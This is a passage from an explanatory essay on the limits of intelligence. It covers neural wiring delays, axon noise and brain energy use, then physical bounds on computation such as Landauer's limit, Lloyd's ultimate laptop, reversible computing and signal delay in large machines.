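Signals also take longer to travel along longer fibres unless they move faster, and faster fibres have to be thicker. In Scientific American, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster. Speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of width, so doubling the speed requires an axon four times as wide, with four times the energy use and sixteen times the cross-section. Myelinated fibres need much less extra energy and space, because their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width.

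*Time is of the essence* (1994), by Ringo and colleagues, estimated that a signal takes over 25 milliseconds to travel one way along the average myelinated fibre between the temporal lobes, on opposite sides of the human brain. Such a fibre is less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Hofman gives times of 1 to 5 milliseconds for the fastest fibres across the cortex, but these are thick, and a brain has room for only a limited number.

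If the path between the temporal lobes is 15 cm, a delay of 25 milliseconds means that signals travel at 6 metres a second. A brain twice as wide would have eight times the volume, but the path would only double to 30 cm and the delay to 50 milliseconds. The table shows the delays in brains with the same shape and fibres.

| Brain volume | Width compared with a human brain | One crossing | Ten crossings |
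|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 cm³ | 1 | 25 ms | 0.25 s |
| 2,800 cm³ | 1.26 | 31 ms | 0.31 s |
| 3,500 cm³ | 1.36 | 34 ms | 0.34 s |
| 11,200 cm³ | 2 | 50 ms | 0.50 s |

The brain in the last row could keep the delay at 25 milliseconds by doubling the speed of its fibres. Each myelinated fibre would then be twice as wide and twice as long, with eight times the volume. Since the whole brain is also eight times as large, the same number of fibres would take up the same share of it. But if the number of fibres also rose eightfold to serve the extra neurons, the wiring would take up 64 times the volume.

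Real brains don't do this. Axons get thicker in larger brains, but not by enough to prevent longer delays. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* concludes that brains probably give up some computing power to save space and energy.

Ringo and colleagues thought that one crossing between the hemispheres would be tolerable but that tasks needing several would become very slow. They suggested that brains avoid this delay by keeping all the neurons for such a task in one hemisphere, and that this is why the hemispheres specialise. They predicted strong specialisation in elephants and whales as well.

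The table also suggests that delay alone is a fairly mild limit on growth. A brain two and a half times the size of ours would have delays about a third longer, and only for tasks that involve distant regions. These delays arise because nerve fibres carry signals slowly, whereas light would cover 15 cm in half a nanosecond.

### Why neurons cannot shrink much further

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances signals travel and leave room for more neurons, but noise in the *ion channels* prevents this. Neurons' electrical signals depend on these proteins, which open and close to let electrically charged atoms through the outer membrane. The channels are so small that the random motion of molecules can flip them open or shut.

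A neuron gets a reliable signal by combining many channels. If *N* channels open and close independently, the number open varies randomly by roughly 1/√*N* of its average. This is about 1% with 10,000 channels and about 10% with 100. Thin axons have fewer channels, and each channel has a larger effect on the voltage.

Faisal, White and Laughlin (2005) used computer models of rat and squid axons to find how thin an axon can be before this becomes unmanageable. *Axon size matters* explains that a random burst of channel activity can set off a signal the neuron never sent, and that these false signals become exponentially more frequent as the axon gets thinner. They start to obscure real signals below a diameter of about 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

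Axons above this limit are also imperfect. In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) sent the same series of signals down a simulated axon 60 times. The axon was 0.2 micrometres wide, the average for one common type of fibre in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. It added about one false signal a second. The timing of the real signals varied by 0.38 milliseconds at the start and about 0.6 milliseconds after 2 millimetres, and the information carried by each signal fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. Few signals were lost, and axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

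The same problems appeared in rat and squid axons, which have different channels and work at very different temperatures, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of channel. When Faisal and Laughlin changed the channels' properties by up to 50%, either the problems remained or the axon became unusable.

Laughlin gives a higher limit of 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres in Scientific American. The lower limit fits the anatomy better, since some working pain fibres are only 0.1 micrometres wide. Local axons in the cortex average about 0.3 micrometres, so they could evolve to be somewhat thinner. At 0.1 micrometres they would take up a ninth of the space, but signals would travel about 1.7 times more slowly and the axons would be close to failing.

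Cell bodies have a similar limit of about 3 micrometres in diameter. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* adds that very small compartments probably don't have room for enough mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. Channels could instead evolve to be stiffer, so that random motion opened them less often, but the neuron would then need more energy to open them.

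### What the brain spends its energy on

In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. On these figures, cutting the energy used for communication by 3% would save about as much as eliminating the energy used for computation.

The ratio depends on what counts as communication. Scientific American attributes 80% of the cortex's energy use to it. An earlier estimate that Sandberg cites puts only about 13% of the whole brain's energy into firing signals and 38% into keeping neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that later experiments and corrected calculations point to *synapses*, the contacts between neurons, as the largest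 users of energy. A synapse passes on a message but also helps determine how strongly that message affects the next neuron, so researchers could reasonably assign its energy use to either category.

Energy also limits how fast a brain can work. In the energy budget Sandberg cites, neurons firing more than 3.1 times a second on average would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Sandberg infers that the brain doesn't have enough energy for more than 1% of its neurons to fire at once. A brain with a larger energy supply might therefore do more per second without growing, as long as the blood could carry away the heat.

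The brain is still far less efficient than physics allows. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 10<sup>8</sup> times the theoretical minimum energy.

### Elephants, whales and the number of neurons

An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kg, compared with 1.4 kg for a human's. So a mammal with a large enough body can have a brain far larger than ours, despite the demands of birth, growth, feeding and cooling. Elephants are fairly intelligent, but not more intelligent than humans.

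One reason is that about 97% of the neurons in an elephant's brain are in the cerebellum. Elephant neurons are also about six times as large as human neurons, so fewer fit in a given space and signals have further to travel.

Primates are unusual because most of their cortical neurons stay small even in species with larger brains. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60% more neurons. If this pattern held, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kg.

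In 2005, the neurobiologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke reviewed several possible predictors of animal intelligence. They found that the number of neurons in the cortex, together with the speed of their signals, predicted intelligence better than brain size relative to body size. This would explain why elephants are less intelligent than humans despite having larger brains.

Whales are harder to explain, because a pilot whale's cortex has about 37 billion neurons, according to a count cited by Werbos and Wack, more than twice the human figure of 16 billion. Roth attributes whales' lower intelligence to widely spaced neurons and slow signals. Their cortex also lacks the layer that receives most incoming signals in land mammals. But nobody has recorded activity inside a whale's brain during complex behaviour, and an animal without hands has few ways of showing its intelligence. The number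 of cortical neurons is probably a better guide to intelligence than volume, but neither measures it.

The usual way of comparing brain size with body size is inaccurate for the largest mammals. It assumes that brain mass rises with about the ¾ power of body mass, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found a curve that flattens as bodies get larger, so the biggest mammals have smaller brains than a straight line predicts. This could be because very large brains take too many resources or because they bring these animals too little benefit, and the curve doesn't show which.

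### Hofman's maximum

Hofman argues that a primate brain would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the volume of ours. The estimate is based on how the brain's tissues grow in monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter grows almost in proportion to the whole brain, but white matter, the brain's wiring, grows faster, as about the 1.24 power of brain volume. Subtracting both from the total gives the volume left for everything else, including the cerebellum and the brainstem.

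This remaining space grows with the brain until it reaches a maximum of 366 cm³ in a brain of 3,575 cm³, then shrinks as white matter crowds it out. A brain of about 8,750 cm³ would consist entirely of cortex and its wiring.

The model therefore predicts volumes, so Hofman has to infer what they mean for performance. A brain slightly past the peak would have more cortex and a little less of everything else. Hofman expects it to be worse at combining information, which is plausible, but nobody has shown by measurement that intelligence would peak at the same size.

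Other estimates can be set beside this one:

| What happens | Brain volume | Compared with a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| The openings of the cortical folds reach their largest total area | 2,800 cm³ | 2 times |
| Information processing per second peaks, according to Cochrane and colleagues | about 2,800 cm³ | 2 times |
| The space outside the cortex peaks, according to Hofman | about 3,500 cm³ | 2.5 times |
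| Cortex and wiring fill the whole brain | 8,750 cm³ | 6 times |
| Heat and energy become a limit on their own | at least 14,000 cm³ | at least 10 times |

The model by Cochrane and colleagues is more relevant here because it estimates processing rather than volume. It puts the human brain's processing 20–30% below the maximum for a brain of its type. The best such brain would therefore process about 25–43% more information per second than ours, despite being twice as large. It is unclear how much more intelligent this would make it, because the value of extra computation depends on the problem and the method.

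The first three estimates agree fairly well, but they all assume that a larger brain would follow the same basic design as ours. Hofman admits that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve, but sees no gradual path to a substantially better brain within the present design. Roth reports that the circuits for vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals, which suggests that evolution may have few good alternatives left to find.

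On the other hand, human neurons seem to have changed fairly recently in evolution. Werbos and Wack describe a study of one type of cortical neuron in ten mammals, from a tiny shrew to humans. In nine of them, including macaques, ion channel density followed a single rule, but human neurons had far fewer channels than the rule predicted. Werbos and Wack suggest that this saves energy, which the brain may use for long-distance wiring instead. If so, a design that had lasted through most of mammalian evolution could still be improved.

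### How close the biological ceiling is

The limits that food, birth and childhood place on brain size depend on the kind of body. Cooking, farming and surgery have already loosened these limits for humans, and elephants and whales got around them by evolving large bodies. The limits help to explain why human brains stopped growing at their present size, but we can learn little from them about how large a brain can get.

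The limits on wiring, signal speed and axon width are more serious, because they apply to any animal whose brain is made of neurons. They are partly due to general physics, since random molecular motion would disturb very small switches of any kind and signals always take time to travel. But their exact values depend on the properties of proteins in salty water, which evolution has no way to replace with metal or glass. These limits therefore affect the biological ceiling on intelligence but hardly affect the physical one.

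The estimates suggest that the most useful size for a primate brain that only gets bigger is two to three times the size of ours, and that the gains up to that point would be modest. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit even then, but expects each addition to bring less than the one before. If growing were the only way for brains to become more intelligent, the biological limit would be fairly close to human intelligence. But as Yudkowsky argued, most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably came from better ways of processing information. None of these models can be used to estimate how much further such improvements could go in a brain of the present size.

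## The energy, speed and memory limits physics sets on computation

Machines do not have to be built from neurons, but they do have to obey thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and relativity. Physicists have used these theories to derive the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, the maximum number of operations per second for a given amount of energy, and the maximum memory for a given size and energy. These bounds apply to any arrangement of matter, so they help set the physical limits on intelligence.

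### The heat released by erasing a bit

In the 1950s, von Neumann speculated that every logical operation in a computer must release a minimum amount of heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that only operations that lose information have to do so. NOT loses no information, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. AND does lose information, because it gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

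Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, outlines the reasoning behind Landauer's limit:

1. The laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state.
2. Erasing a bit resets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1. The difference between the two cases must therefore survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules.
3. This doubles the number of states the surroundings could be in. Entropy is *k* times the natural logarithm of that number, so it rises by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant.
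4. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at an absolute temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

At body temperature, 310 K, this is about 3.0 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A brain that uses 20 watts can therefore erase at most 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

The relevant temperature for the brain is that of the blood and skull, even on a cold day, because the brain has to get rid of its heat through them (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Open Philanthropy's 2020 notes from conversations with a physicist). A computer in deep space at 3 K could erase about a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at body temperature. Refrigerating a computer on Earth to 3 K would not save energy overall, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

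The argument assumes that nobody can track where the lost information went. It also assumes that the machine keeps running, since a machine could temporarily store a limited amount of entropy in its own parts. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, physicists still dispute some of the details, but Riedel is very confident that the limit applies to the brain.

### How energy limits speed

A quantum system needs time to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its starting state. The less energy the system has, the longer this takes.

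The simplest example is a quantum bit that is an equal combination of two energy levels, 0 and *E*<sub>1</sub>. Its average energy, *E*, is half of *E*<sub>1</sub>. The two parts of the combination drift out of step at a rate of *E*<sub>1</sub>/ħ, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. When they are half a cycle apart, the bit has flipped from 0 to 1. This takes

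*t* = πħ/*E*<sub>1</sub> = πħ/2*E*

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) operations a second, or about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> for each joule.

Splitting the work among more parts does not raise this total. If a computer divides its energy equally among ten logic gates, each gate can run only a tenth as fast as one gate with all the energy.

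The energy in this formula is the energy the computer contains while it works, measured from its lowest possible energy state. The computer does not have to use it up. Landauer's limit applies to the energy a computer loses as heat when it erases bits, so a machine that erased nothing could in principle keep reusing the same energy to flip bits.

Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit, usually written as *mc*<sup>2</sup>/*h*, where *m* is the computer's mass, *c* is the speed of light and *h* is 2πħ. It allows about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second per kilogram, a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin figure. Bremermann derived it from Heisenberg's uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd reports criticisms that the derivation misinterpreted the relation and overlooked the fact that several quantum states can have the same energy. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed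 that a precise measurement of energy doesn't need a long time, as people had often taken the relation to mean. However, a state with an energy spread of Δ*E* does need at least πħ/2Δ*E* to change into a state distinguishable from it, so the criticism affects Bremermann's derivation much more than the size of the result.

### How size and energy limit memory

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information can fit inside a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E*:

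bits ≤ 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2)

A thought experiment with a black hole shows where the limit on an object's entropy comes from. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, so it rises when something falls in. Suppose an object with energy *E* falls into a black hole of about the same radius, *R*. The object's energy raises the black hole's entropy by 4π*kRE*/ħ*c*. If the object held more entropy than that, the total entropy of the universe would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Lowering the object slowly to the edge of the black hole before letting go adds less energy, which halves the limit to 2π*kRE*/ħ*c*. Dividing by *k* ln 2 converts this entropy to bits.

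The bound assumes that the second law holds for black holes, which nobody has been able to test directly. It also counts all the energy in the object's mass. For a brain of 1.4 kg and 1,400 cm³, it allows about 2.5 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these ideas to find the limits of an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It contains 9.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules by *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, so the Margolus–Levitin bound allows at most 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second.

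To estimate memory, Lloyd supposed that all of this mass had turned into light, which would fill the litre at a temperature of about 590 million K. The entropy of light is 4*E*/3*T*, which here is 2.0 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules per kelvin, or about 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. Including other kinds of particles would raise the figure only slightly. Bekenstein's bound for the same mass and volume is about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits, but that is only an upper limit and does not describe anything that could store that many bits.

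This computer would be highly parallel. Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times a second, or more than eight billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to travel ten centimetres. Distant parts would therefore have to do most of their computing without exchanging signals.

Lloyd assumes complete control of the computer to find the limit, not to design a machine. The computer would be a ball of plasma as hot as a nuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to control that, let alone program it.

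Error correction would also limit the computer's speed, because it erases bits, and this releases heat that has to leave through the computer's surface. Even if the surface radiated as much heat as its temperature allowed, the computer could handle only about one error per ten billion operations. At that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need to replace all its energy several times every nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

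A computer made of ordinary matter is less far-fetched. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei, and existing quantum computers store bits on single nuclei and atoms. If each nucleus held one bit and took part in 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the computer would perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. Moving information in and out would be hard. At 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second, reading even 10<sup>23</sup> bits once would take more than 3,000 years.

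Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005), in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argue that the limits on speed are tighter. Ordinary quantum mechanics assumes a perfect clock, but a more accurate clock has to be more massive, and too much mass in a small space becomes a black hole. They take the smallest possible error in measuring a time *t* to be about

*t*<sub>P</sub><sup>2/3</sup> × *t*<sup>1/3</sup>

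where *t*<sub>P</sub> is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds. Imperfect timing gradually spoils quantum states and so causes errors. The errors get worse as the energy per gate rises, and the computer cannot send information about them to a correcting device faster than light.

For Lloyd's computer, this lowers the maximum to about 10<sup>47</sup> operations a second if it spreads the work over many gates, or 10<sup>42</sup> if it puts all its energy into one operation at a time. A computer that stores its bits on atomic nuclei is hardly affected and can still reach 10<sup>40</sup> in parallel. These bounds are less certain than Lloyd's because they depend on ideas about quantum gravity, for which physicists have no accepted theory.

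Even computers at these limits could not solve every problem by brute force. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) takes an earlier estimate that the universe has performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations and calculates that a search through all possible programs using that many operations might miss any pattern that takes more than about 400 bits to describe.

### Where the brain sits on this scale

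Comparing the brain with these limits requires an estimate of how much it computes. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares several methods of estimating this and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. One method counts the operations needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what they do. Another starts with a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses Landauer's limit and the brain's energy supply to calculate an upper bound.

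Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Methods based on modelling neurons give a plausible range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. Carlsmith puts the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%, but stresses that none of this evidence is conclusive. These figures are estimates of what would be enough for a computer, not counts of what the brain does, since neurons do not work with floating-point numbers.

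We also need to know how many bits a FLOP erases. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that arithmetic on numbers of *N* bits loses between *N* and *N* log *N* bits. For 10-bit numbers, the lower figure is ten erasures per FLOP. The minimum power needed to match the brain is then

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second × 10 erasures × 3.0 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules = 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> watts

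The brain uses 20 watts, about 670,000 times the Landauer minimum of 30 microwatts for 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. For Carlsmith's range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second, the brain uses between about 10<sup>8</sup> and 10<sup>4</sup> times the minimum. At 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a second, the minimum would be 30 watts, more than the brain uses.

Other ways of counting give very different gaps. Sandberg uses a simple model in which a neuron loses about one bit of information each time it fires. If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second, the minimum power is about 2.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> watts, and the brain uses 11 orders of magnitude more.

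At the other extreme, Sandberg considers a detailed simulation of the electric currents in neurons, which takes 1.2 million FLOP a second for each small compartment of a cell. If each neuron has 8,000 synapses and each synapse counts as a compartment, the brain would have enough energy for only about eight erasures per FLOP. With ten erasures per FLOP, the brain would break the Landauer limit, so it cannot be doing that much irreversible computation. A simpler model reproduces neurons' behaviour with about a hundredth of the arithmetic, which suggests that much of the detail is unnecessary.

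Riedel thinks the brain is very unlikely to be close to the limit. Most of what happens in a cell keeps it alive and has nothing to do with computation, but still produces heat. Cells also sometimes use billions of molecules to send a message of about five bits, according to Open Philanthropy's notes.

The brain is much further from the limits on speed and memory. Its memory figure in the table assumes about 5 bits per synapse. That estimate comes from *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), a LessWrong post about how close the brain is to physical limits. The operations are not all of the same kind, because one FLOP consists of many simple steps.

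| Computer | Operations a second | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 1 kg of ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Lloyd's computer with Gambini and colleagues' limit | 10<sup>47</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Lloyd's computer | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 1 kg compressed into a black hole, according to Lloyd | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

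The last row shows that the limits on speed and memory do not always rise together. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole lets signals cross it much sooner, but it can then store only about ten times as many bits as a brain.

### Do wires put the brain near a practical limit?

Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain's energy efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit, which fits the calculation from Carlsmith's estimate. Cannell argues that this is misleading, because a computer that worked at the Landauer limit would be useless. He thinks the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the best energy efficiency possible for a machine of its size. If he is right, engineers who matched the brain's efficiency would have little room to improve on it, and AI would progress more slowly after that.

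Cannell starts with the risk that random heat flips a bit. The probability is roughly *e*<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>, where *E* is the energy that holds the bit in place. At the Landauer energy of *kT* ln 2, the probability is one half, so the bit is useless. At 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules), over 50 times the Landauer energy, it is about 10<sup>−17</sup> at room temperature.

Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and passing a bit reliably through each tile takes the same energy again. At 1 electronvolt per tile, sending a bit one millimetre takes roughly 100 femtojoules (10<sup>−13</sup> joules). Using less reliable signals with error correction could lower this to about 10 femtojoules. Real computer chips use similar amounts.

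The brain has about a billion metres of wiring. If each fibre carries 10 bits a second, the minimum is about

10<sup>9</sup> metres × 10 bits a second × 10<sup>−10</sup> joules per bit per metre = 1 watt

Cannell adds a similar amount for synapses. He compares a synapse to a device that multiplies two numbers with 8-bit precision, or one part in 256, by adding up many charged particles. As with ion channels, the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of particles, so this precision takes 256<sup>2</sup>, or about 65,000, particles. Cannell estimates that this work takes at least 0.1 to 1 watt across the whole brain. Since the brain uses 10 to 20 watts, it would have little energy to spare.

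In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil objects to each step. Holding a bit firmly in place may take 1 electronvolt, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. A digital circuit could also multiply two 8-bit numbers by erasing 16 bits, using about 0.3 electronvolts, while Cannell's version needs about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

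In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes explains that chips lose so much energy in their wires because engineers run the wires at the same voltage as the transistors, which is simpler than using two voltages. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about (500/0.7)<sup>2</sup>, or 500,000, times as much energy as they need. Tiny voltage converters or more sensitive switches could avoid most of this loss. Some of these devices have worked in laboratories, but Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

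Byrnes also rejects the picture of a wire as a row of separate bits. When the voltage rises at one end of a short wire, it rises along the whole wire almost at once, so no part has an old bit to erase. *Resistive heat loss is not the same as heat loss from Landauer's principle*, another reply to Cannell, argues that wires get warm because of electrical resistance, which engineers can change by orders of magnitude, and that Landauer's limit does not determine how much heat they produce.

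A calculation by the user spxtr tests Cannell's minimum against a real cable. When 1 watt of signal enters a 100-metre coaxial cable at a frequency of 5 gigahertz, 0.094 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel shows that the cable could carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is then

0.906 watts / (1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits a second × 100,000 mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

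This is less than a hundredth of even Cannell's lower figure. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports the calculation as one of the winning entries in a contest to check Cannell's claims. The contest's organiser, who had been very sympathetic to Cannell, became much more sceptical and now thinks the tile model is probably invalid. The example shows that Cannell's minimum is not a law of physics, but it leaves open whether a chip's wires could do as well, since they are far thinner than a coaxial cable.

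Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which do not recover the energy in their bits, and agreed that he should have said so more carefully. He considers the alternatives impractical for the foreseeable future.

With that qualification, his argument is more useful for the biological ceiling than for the physical one, because engineers do not have to send signals the way nerve fibres do. Nerve fibres rebuild their signals along the way, and then have to pump charged atoms back across the membrane. Sandberg cites an estimate that each jump between gaps in a fibre's insulation takes 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, about 1.7 million times the Landauer limit.

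Even if the brain is highly efficient, its performance is not necessarily the maximum possible, because machines can use far more than the brain's 20 watts. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* points out that birds fly very efficiently, but planes are much faster because they burn more fuel.

### Computing without erasing

Only losing information has to produce heat, so a computer that never lost any could avoid Landauer's limit. This is called *reversible computing*, and the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way.

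One building block of reversible computing is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Unlike an ordinary AND gate, it keeps its inputs, and running it a second time restores the original bits.

Keeping everything soon fills the memory with intermediate results. Erasing them would release the heat that the computer was meant to avoid, so Bennett's method clears them by running backwards:

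1. Run the computation forwards and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards until the intermediate results are gone.

This takes about twice as long as an ordinary computation, and needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results at once. In 1989, Bennett described how to use less memory by taking more time. The computer saves its state at the halfway point, finishes the second half, and then runs the first half backwards to clear the saved state. It can split each half in the same way, and so on. Each level of halving doubles the number of stretches in the computation but triples the work.

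For a computation of 1,024 stretches, which is ten levels of halving, the costs are:

| Method | Saved states | Stretches run |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every state, then run backwards | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| Repeated halving | 11 | 59,049 |

The second method needs about a hundredth of the memory but takes 58 times as long as an ordinary computation. Other versions fall in between. Open Philanthropy's notes give a slowdown of about two to three times for large computations, which is realistic when memory is plentiful.

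A reversible computer still has to erase some bits to get blank memory for new inputs and answers, but Riedel expects these to be a small part of most interesting computations. It also has to erase bits to correct errors, which releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each error.

Reversible computing also has to run slowly to release little heat. Releasing no heat at all would take infinitely long, because any change that happens at a finite rate involves some friction or resistance. In circuits that raise and lower their voltages gradually, the heat per operation falls roughly in proportion to the speed. A chip running at a tenth of the speed releases a tenth of the heat per operation and a hundredth of the heat per second. With the same total power, a hundred such chips could do ten times as much work as one fast chip. Reversible computing therefore helps more with tasks that many slow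 processors can share than with a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before.

Reversible hardware is much less advanced than the theory. Lloyd mentions electronic circuits with reversible logic that released considerably less heat than conventional ones. But according to Open Philanthropy's notes, ordinary computers in 2020 lost thousands of times *kT* in every operation for other reasons, so making their logic reversible would have saved almost nothing. In the 2023 debate about his post, Cannell described the field as little more than one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Hardware for training AI was still many orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit in 2026, so engineers can make large gains before they need reversible logic.

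### How much a machine can learn per joule

Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, regardless of what the bit represents. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) try to connect energy more closely with intelligence by defining two measures of efficiency, one for learning and one for control.

For learning, they use *epiplexity*, which is how much an agent's internal state reveals about the hidden structure of its environment. If a maze has eight equally likely layouts, finding out the layout is worth log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits. Exploring the same maze again adds nothing. In their notation, the gain is

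Δ*I* = *I*(*W*<sub>after</sub>; *Z* | *W*<sub>before</sub>)

This is the number of bits about the environment *Z* that the agent's state *W* contains after an episode of learning, beyond what it contained before. Dividing this number by the energy used gives *epiplexity per joule*.

The agent learns about the environment only through data, so it cannot gain more bits about the environment than it takes in. If it keeps reusing the same memory, taking in each bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat on average. It can therefore learn at most 1/(*kT* ln 2) bits about the environment per joule of heat, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per joule at 300 K.

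The energy limit applies to an agent only if it reuses its memory. An agent given blank memory can copy information into it reversibly, producing almost no heat. Whoever prepared the blank memory used the energy instead, and Takahashi and Hayashi conclude that a fair comparison has to count it.

Takahashi and Hayashi measure control by *empowerment*, which is how much influence an agent's actions have over what it will later observe. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment. *Empowerment per joule* divides this by the energy the actions take. They expect its limit to be roughly the same size as the one for learning, but offer it only as a benchmark.

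Nobody knows the full hidden structure of data such as human language, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how much better a model compresses text instead. They compare two language models from the Pythia family, one with 410 million adjustable numbers and one with a billion. The larger model needs about 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Over a billion tokens, this saves 450 million bits. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule.

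This seems to be more than 21 orders of magnitude below the limit, but the comparison means little because the figure depends on the length of the test. Testing the same two models on ten billion tokens would give 1 bit per joule, although neither would have learned more. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that such numbers depend on conventions and are useful only for comparing systems on the same test.

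They do not offer a universal score for intelligence, and they leave the design of specific tests to future work. Someone also has to decide what counts as the structure of an environment, and the real world may have no single right answer. An agent may learn a great deal of this structure and still not be good at reaching goals, the ability that Legg and Hutter define as intelligence.

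## Signal delay, heat and power supply in large artificial minds

An artificial mind does not have to fit inside a skull, so one way to make it more powerful is to make it bigger. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares how big a brain and a machine could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, so they cover 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way. A spherical brain of this width would have a volume of 0.11 m³, about 80 times that of a human brain. Light in a vacuum covers 1,500 km in the same time, so the machine could have more than 10<sup>19</sup> times the volume of that larger brain. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, which reduces the machine's maximum width to about 1,000 km.

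A machine's parts work much faster than neurons. During a 10-millisecond round trip, a neuron that fires 100 times a second fires once, but a processor that runs at a billion steps a second takes ten million steps. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels only 16 cm during one clock cycle of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A machine 1,000 km wide therefore can't work like a single processor.

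### Delay compared with the speed of thought

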